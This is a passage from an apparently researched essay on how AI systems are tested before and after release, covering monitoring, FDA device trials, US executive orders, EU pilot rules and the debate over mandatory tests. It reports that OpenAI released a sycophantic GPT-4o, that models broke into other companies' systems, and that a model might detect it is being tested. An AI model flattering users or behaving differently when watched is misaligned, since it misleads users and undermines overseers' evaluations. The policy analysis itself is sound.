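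The other view is that some failures don't exist yet when the tests take place, so developers can find them only by monitoring the system in use. Anthropic made a traffic change on 29 August 2025, and no test on 5 August could have measured its effect. The compiler fault depended on how many requests arrived together, which is hard to reproduce without real traffic. The way people use a system also changes. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI wrote that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year before, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. Failure rates can also drift within a single release, as OpenAI's replay study showed.

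The second view is right about the traffic change, but it explains fewer of the failures in the table than the first. Sycophancy and the weakness in Epic's model were both present from the first day. Developers also have a reason to prefer the second view, because it makes a failure seem unavoidable. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly avoid presenting their failures that way in their accounts, and both list tests they should have run.

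There is less evidence than one might expect about how well monitoring works. El Arab and colleagues screened 628 articles about medical AI in the period after its development. Only 18 met their criteria, and only a few of those monitored a system in live use. Some of the 18 describe changes that an overall accuracy figure would hide. In one, the predicted probabilities became less accurate, though the model still ranked patients about as well as before. In another, false alarms varied with the make of the scanner.

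Monitoring finds more visible faults faster. OpenAI recognised sycophancy within days because many people could see it in their own conversations. Anthropic received complaints in early August 2025 but could not distinguish them from the usual ones, and it did not open an investigation until late August. A medical journal reported the weakness in Epic's model only after about three years, because no single doctor sees enough cases to notice that a model misses two-thirds of them.

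Monitoring also finds a fault only after it has affected someone. This may be acceptable for bad code, which a programmer can repair, but not for help with a biological weapon. Even for repairable faults, a staged release can reduce the number of people affected. Anthropic now promises staged releases for changes that might make its models less capable.

The two approaches can also use the same tests. After the faults of 2025, Anthropic decided to run its quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users. Such tests would probably have missed the misdirected requests in the first weeks, when they made up 0.8% of the total, but would have been much more likely to catch them in the hour when the share reached 16%.

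## What the rules require and how often the tests are done

OpenAI, Anthropic and Epic largely chose for themselves which tests to run before release. Makers of AI medical devices have less freedom in the United States, where most such devices need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they go on sale. The FDA publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised, so researchers can count how many went through a trial.

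### Trials of medical devices

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, did this for all the devices on the list by 5 December 2025. They searched a database of medical papers for each device's name together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's pages about the devices and looked for papers reporting those trials.

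The paper links only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. Twelve of these trials had posted results in the registry, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. In three trials, the main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. In 28 it was accuracy or another indirect measure. The paper calls all 34 trials prospective, meaning planned before the data were collected, but its breakdown lists four as retrospective. Without those four, 30 devices (2.2%) have a registered prospective trial.

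Radiology accounts for most of the gap. The search found trials for three of its 1,059 devices, compared with 31 of the 298 devices (about 10%) in all other specialties combined.

The search probably missed some trials, so the true number could be higher than three. The FDA's pages are unlikely to list a trial that began after the device went on sale, and a trial with accuracy as its main measure and deaths as a secondary one would not count as a trial of patient outcomes. Not every device needs a trial of patient outcomes. Software that sharpens an image might need an enormous one to show any effect on deaths, and a good accuracy test may be enough. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort the devices by risk, so we can't tell from their figures how many high-risk devices lack a trial.

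Weaker kinds of testing are more common. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI devices, 24% of which had no clinical performance study. Only 8% of the studies were prospective and 2% were randomised. It also reports that devices approved without clinical validation are 2.8 times more likely to be recalled. But companies that skip validation may be careless in other ways too, so requiring a study might not reduce recalls by that much.

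Trials are rare partly because the FDA seldom requires them. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. That device may itself have qualified through its similarity to an older one, so a chain of devices can go on sale without anyone having tested whether the first one helped patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that investors and insurers reward clearance rather than evidence of benefit, and that a device's software may be obsolete by the time a trial ends.

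They propose three stages: a test on varied stored data before clearance, a study of at least 500 patients in ordinary clinical work around the time of clearance, and, after clearance, a trial of at least 2,000 patients that measures patient-centred outcomes. The second stage would be a pilot. If it included 500 patients and none came to harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm would be 0.6%.

Even the third stage could be too small to detect changes in some outcomes. In the Kenyan trial, the treatment failure rate without AI was 2.0%. If a tool reduced that rate to 1.5%, a trial with 1,000 patients in each group would have only about a one-in-seven chance of detecting the improvement.

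### Secret tests of hacking ability

The United States has no comparable list of chatbots and AI agents, so nobody can calculate what share of them were given a particular test. The federal government tests some of the most advanced models before release, but only a few people know how it tests them.

The tests are based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

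The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". Developers and the government choose these partners together. This early access resembles a limited live pilot, but the order doesn't specify what to measure during it. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

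The White House said on 3 August that its framework for voluntary AI safety tests was final. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. A White House official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House would not disclose who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*), which was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

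The programme may be less voluntary than it sounds. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in December that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". It doesn't name the models or explain why they were rejected. If the report is right, the government can in practice stop a release after a bad result, although the order gives it no such power.

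The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch errors. This is a serious weakness. Researchers found the scoring mistake in the contest for industrial AI agents by analysing the results in detail, but a similar mistake in a classified benchmark could go unnoticed for years.

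The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, but they already work under contract for the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be more independent of the companies than of the government.

The government has good reasons to hide the test questions, since developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. But it could publish more without revealing the questions. MLCommons keeps the official AILuminate prompts secret but publishes its hazard definitions, grading rules and grades. The government could at least publish what kinds of hacking it tests, how many tasks it uses and its margin of error.

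### Disclosure and voluntary programmes

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to publish a system card for each model and a safety framework explaining how they evaluate catastrophic risks. The laws are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and Anthropic supported both, according to The Decoder.

These are transparency laws, and they let each company choose its own tests, so two companies can both comply even if their results can't be compared. The laws' focus on catastrophic risks also leaves out many of the failures that users encounter. For example, a company would not necessarily have to reveal that it had no test for sycophancy.

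Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company is to set up internal controls, hire an external auditor to assess whether they work, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. The accord doesn't prescribe a benchmark or a pilot. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its testing procedure without assessing whether the tests were any good. OpenAI would have passed such an audit in April 2025, when it ran all its required tests on GPT-4o and still released a sycophantic model.

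In July, NIST launched AITE, a voluntary benchmarking platform that tests companies' models on data that NIST keeps hidden (NIST, 2026). NIST publishes the results on a public leaderboard, with measures of uncertainty.

AITE is very small so far. It began with results from one model on three tests, which cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos. The tests measure performance rather than harm, and unlike NIST's ARIA programme, AITE doesn't observe people using the system. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warn against expecting results to carry over to new data and tasks.

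AITE could become more useful to buyers because outside organisations can contribute data. If NIST accepted residents' questions from the state benefits agency, the agency would learn how leading models answer them, and developers could not train on those questions. The agency would still have to test the rest of its chatbot, including the search function and the link to its policy database.

Singapore has concentrated on testing complete applications. In its Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025, which was mainly a trial of testing methods, 17 organisations that used generative AI worked with 16 specialist testing firms. The published lessons were that organisations should choose risks that matter for their own use, not expect suitable test data to exist already, test the steps inside an application as well as its final output, and be careful when using AI models to grade results. Participation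 was voluntary, and the programme gave no one the power to block a release.

### Rules for pilots

The European Union's AI Act goes further by regulating pilots directly. It requires makers of high-risk systems to test them before sale, against metrics and thresholds set in advance. They may include a pilot but don't have to. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and public benefits. In the version adopted in 2024, Article 60 sets conditions for testing such systems in real-world conditions:

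- The company must submit a plan to the national authority and get its approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan generally counts as approved, unless national law rules this out.
- The test may last no longer than six months, with one possible extension of another six.
- Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without a reason. There is an exception for law enforcement where asking for consent would prevent the test.
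- Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions and decisions.
- The company must report serious incidents, and it must fix the problem immediately or else suspend or end the test.

Amsterdam's fraud pilot would have had difficulty meeting these conditions. Welfare applicants can hardly give free consent, and while the city could reverse a decision to refuse benefits, it could not undo an investigator's visit to someone's home. The conditions protect participants well, but they may prevent some of the pilots that would reveal discrimination.

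Under Article 60, the company has to register the test in an EU database and report the outcome to the authority, but the public can see the registration only if the company agrees. If a pilot goes badly, other buyers may never hear of it.

The Act also requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can develop and test AI systems for a limited time under an authority's supervision. The authority can stop the testing if it finds serious risks that the company can't reduce. Companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith avoid administrative fines under the Act, which gives them a reason to reveal problems. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so a developer planning a pilot should check the current conditions and dates.

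US federal agencies must test "high-impact" AI before using it, under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency can exempt a pilot from the memorandum's minimum practices, including this testing, if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks it. The agency is still supposed to follow the practices where practicable.

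Exempting pilots allows an agency to expose people to a system before running cheaper tests that put nobody at risk. The exemption has some logic, since a pilot is itself a test, but a better rule would exempt pilots only from requirements that the agency can't meet without live use.

| Rule or programme | Does it ask for a benchmark or a pilot? | Must anyone publish the results? | Can a bad result block release? |
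|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's 510(k) procedure | Neither in general; companies often use accuracy tests on stored data | A summary | Yes, if the device is not equivalent to an existing one |
| Executive Order 14409 | A classified benchmark, for companies that volunteer | No | Not officially |
| California and New York laws | Neither; the company chooses its tests | Yes, a summary | No, they mainly require disclosure |
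| White House accord | Neither; auditors assess internal controls | No, reports go to the company's board | No |
| NIST's AITE | A benchmark, for companies that volunteer | Yes | No |
| Singapore's assurance pilot | Tests of complete applications, for volunteers | General lessons and case studies | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Tests against thresholds set in advance; a pilot is optional | Pilot records are usually not public | Yes, if the system doesn't meet the Act's requirements |
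| Memorandum M-25-21 | Testing before use; pilots can be exempt | No | Yes, agencies must stop using systems that don't comply |

### The dispute over mandatory tests

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that Congress go beyond disclosure and require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators and disclose the results. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and AI that speeds up AI development. Under the proposal, the government could delay or block a release that posed a catastrophic risk.

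On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, renewed the call and suggested placing evaluators inside AI companies. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he also proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would benefit from rules their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. He argues that a big company can spread the fixed cost of testing over a single family of models, while businesses that make many small custom models cannot.

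Anthropic's June proposal would partly meet this objection. It would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and only if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. Most start-ups would be exempt, but safety advocates have long pointed out that small models that anyone can download and modify can also be dangerous. Lawmakers can't fully satisfy both sides, because any threshold low enough to include these models would also cover many of the companies Sacks wants to protect.

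The best argument for a mandatory test is that every developer would have to take it and publish the result. At present, companies choose their own tests, and outsiders hear mostly about the failures that tests missed. If developers had to register their tests in advance and report all the results, researchers could compare companies and check which tests predict harm. Abulibdeh and colleagues want similar registration for medical AI, because companies seldom publish negative results. The government could require this without having the power to block releases.

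Giving the government power to block releases could prevent more harm, but it would also cause errors. Suppose that five of 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of dangerous models but also fails 10% of safe ones. The government would block four dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones. Among the models released, the dangerous share would fall from 5% to about 1.2%. But one dangerous model would still go on sale, and buyers might check it less carefully because it had official approval. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe a similar effect in medicine, where companies use FDA clearance to sell devices in countries that can't test them independently.

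A 30-day window is long enough for most benchmarks but not for a user study like the laboratory trial with novices, which took eight weeks after recruitment. A short legal deadline would lead evaluators to use benchmarks even where a study with people would be more informative, but a long one would delay access to useful models, including those that find security flaws, for people who need them.

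Companies would also have a stronger reason to tune their models to a test if the models had to pass it before they could be sold. Evaluators could limit this by keeping the questions secret, but then outsiders couldn't check the test, and a model might still detect that it was being tested.

The effect of a mandatory test depends on the staff and powers of the agency that runs it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal under which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. If the agency had enough staff for ten evaluations a year and developers released 20 models, half would go out without an evaluation. The institute suggests that because there are only about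 five leading developers, the government could run the tests itself, which might be faster and more independent than creating a new industry of private assessors.

The Decoder reports that Amodei compares the system he wants to the Federal Aviation Administration's aircraft inspections. But developers change AI products far more often than manufacturers change an approved aircraft. Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026 came from changes to servers, settings and instructions, so a test of the model before its first release would have missed them. A law would have to specify which changes require a new test. If every change required one, a company might have to wait weeks to repair a fault, but if only new models did, the law would not cover many of the failures that users notice.
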